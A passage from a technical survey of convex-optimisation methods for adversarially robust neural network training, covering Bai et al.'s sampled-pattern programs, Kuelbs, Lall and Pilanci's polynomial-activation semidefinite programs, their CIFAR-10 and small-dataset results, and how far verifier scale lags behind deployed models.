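The attack calculation is exact for networks that satisfy these constraints. But the constraints exclude every network with a unit that switches on or off inside one of the balls, and the best robust network may be one of those, so the program's optimal value is an upper bound on the lowest robust loss. The calculation covers only the training examples, so new inputs still need a verifier.

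### Too many patterns

The number of patterns limits the method. There are at most 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r patterns for n examples whose data matrix has rank r. This bound is polynomial in n for a fixed r but exponential in r. For 600 examples with 147 features, it is about 10^156.

Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random. They prove that if the learner samples at least (n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 patterns, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chance that one more random pattern would lower the loss is at most ψ. The required number of patterns grows linearly with n and does not depend on the rank. But the program has constraints for every pair of a pattern and an example, so its size grows quadratically with n. The theorem also doesn't bound the gap between the loss and the optimum.

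They tested the method on 600 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, reduced to 147 numbers each, with ε = 10 (presumably on a pixel scale of 0 to 255). With ψ = ξ = 0.1, the theorem requires 60,099 patterns. They used 36, so its guarantee does not apply. They averaged the results over seven runs and used the same repeated gradient attack as in adversarial training.

| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Training objective |
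|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, ordinary | 79.6% | 45.6% | 0.315 |
| Convex program, ordinary | 81.0% | 0.4% | 0.007 |
| Gradient descent, adversarial | 76.6% | 62.4% | 0.822 |
| Convex program, robust | 78.4% | 66.8% | 0.651 |

The robust convex program reached a lower training objective than adversarial training, even though it minimises an upper bound over a restricted set of networks. This suggests that gradient descent stopped well short of the best network. The ordinary convex program fitted the unperturbed images almost perfectly but failed on nearly every attacked one, which shows the risk of optimising the wrong loss.

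### Polynomial activations

*Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) replaces the ReLU with a rough quadratic approximation, 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47. The network's score is then a quadratic function of the input, regardless of the number of hidden units. For ℓ2 attacks, the S-lemma solves the attack problem exactly, as it does for the quadratic classifiers described earlier.

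Training becomes convex because the score depends on the hidden weights only through sums such as Σ αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ. The learner optimises two matrices with no negative eigenvalues instead of the individual weights. Kuelbs and colleagues prove that this semidefinite program has the same optimal value as robust training of the network if every uⱼ has length 1 and the penalty is the sum of the |αⱼ|. The network needs at most 2(d + 1) hidden units for d inputs.

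Both the learner's and the attacker's problems can be solved exactly and efficiently here, but the network can represent only quadratic scores. The program is also large, with one constraint on a (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix for each example, and d is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Kuelbs and colleagues solved the program for two small data sets. On breast cancer data, robust and ordinary training both reached 99.3% accuracy without an attack. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.9, the robust network was accurate on 76.4% of examples and the ordinary one on 15.0%. On radar data, robust training lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 80.3% without an attack but raised it from 52.1% to 64.8% under an attack of size 0.25. The attacks used the one-step fast gradient sign method, which can miss the worst input change when the score is quadratic.

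For CIFAR-10, they retrained only the last two layers of a pre-trained 18-layer network. With ReLUs and 500 sampled patterns, accuracy under an attack of size 8/255 rose from 17.0% to 40.1%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. The convex program protects against changes to the features that enter the last two layers, but the attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers can amplify those changes, so these test results don't guarantee accuracy against other attacks of the same size. The attack may have been weak, because strong attacks of this size usually reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to nearly zero.

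### The distance to deployed models

Bai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks have at most 72 hidden units, or 10,656 weights. Verifiers handle far larger networks. The largest in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 of the competition's problems use it, and in some of them the attacker can change just one pixel. The competition's two transformers for classifying images use the architecture behind modern language models but have at most 76,000 parameters.

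Developers rarely publish the sizes of leading commercial language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

The competition's language problems avoid this scale by verifying only a small part of the system. A language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks the small network on a box around the vectors of several rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, so a new rewording has no certificate if its vector falls outside the box.
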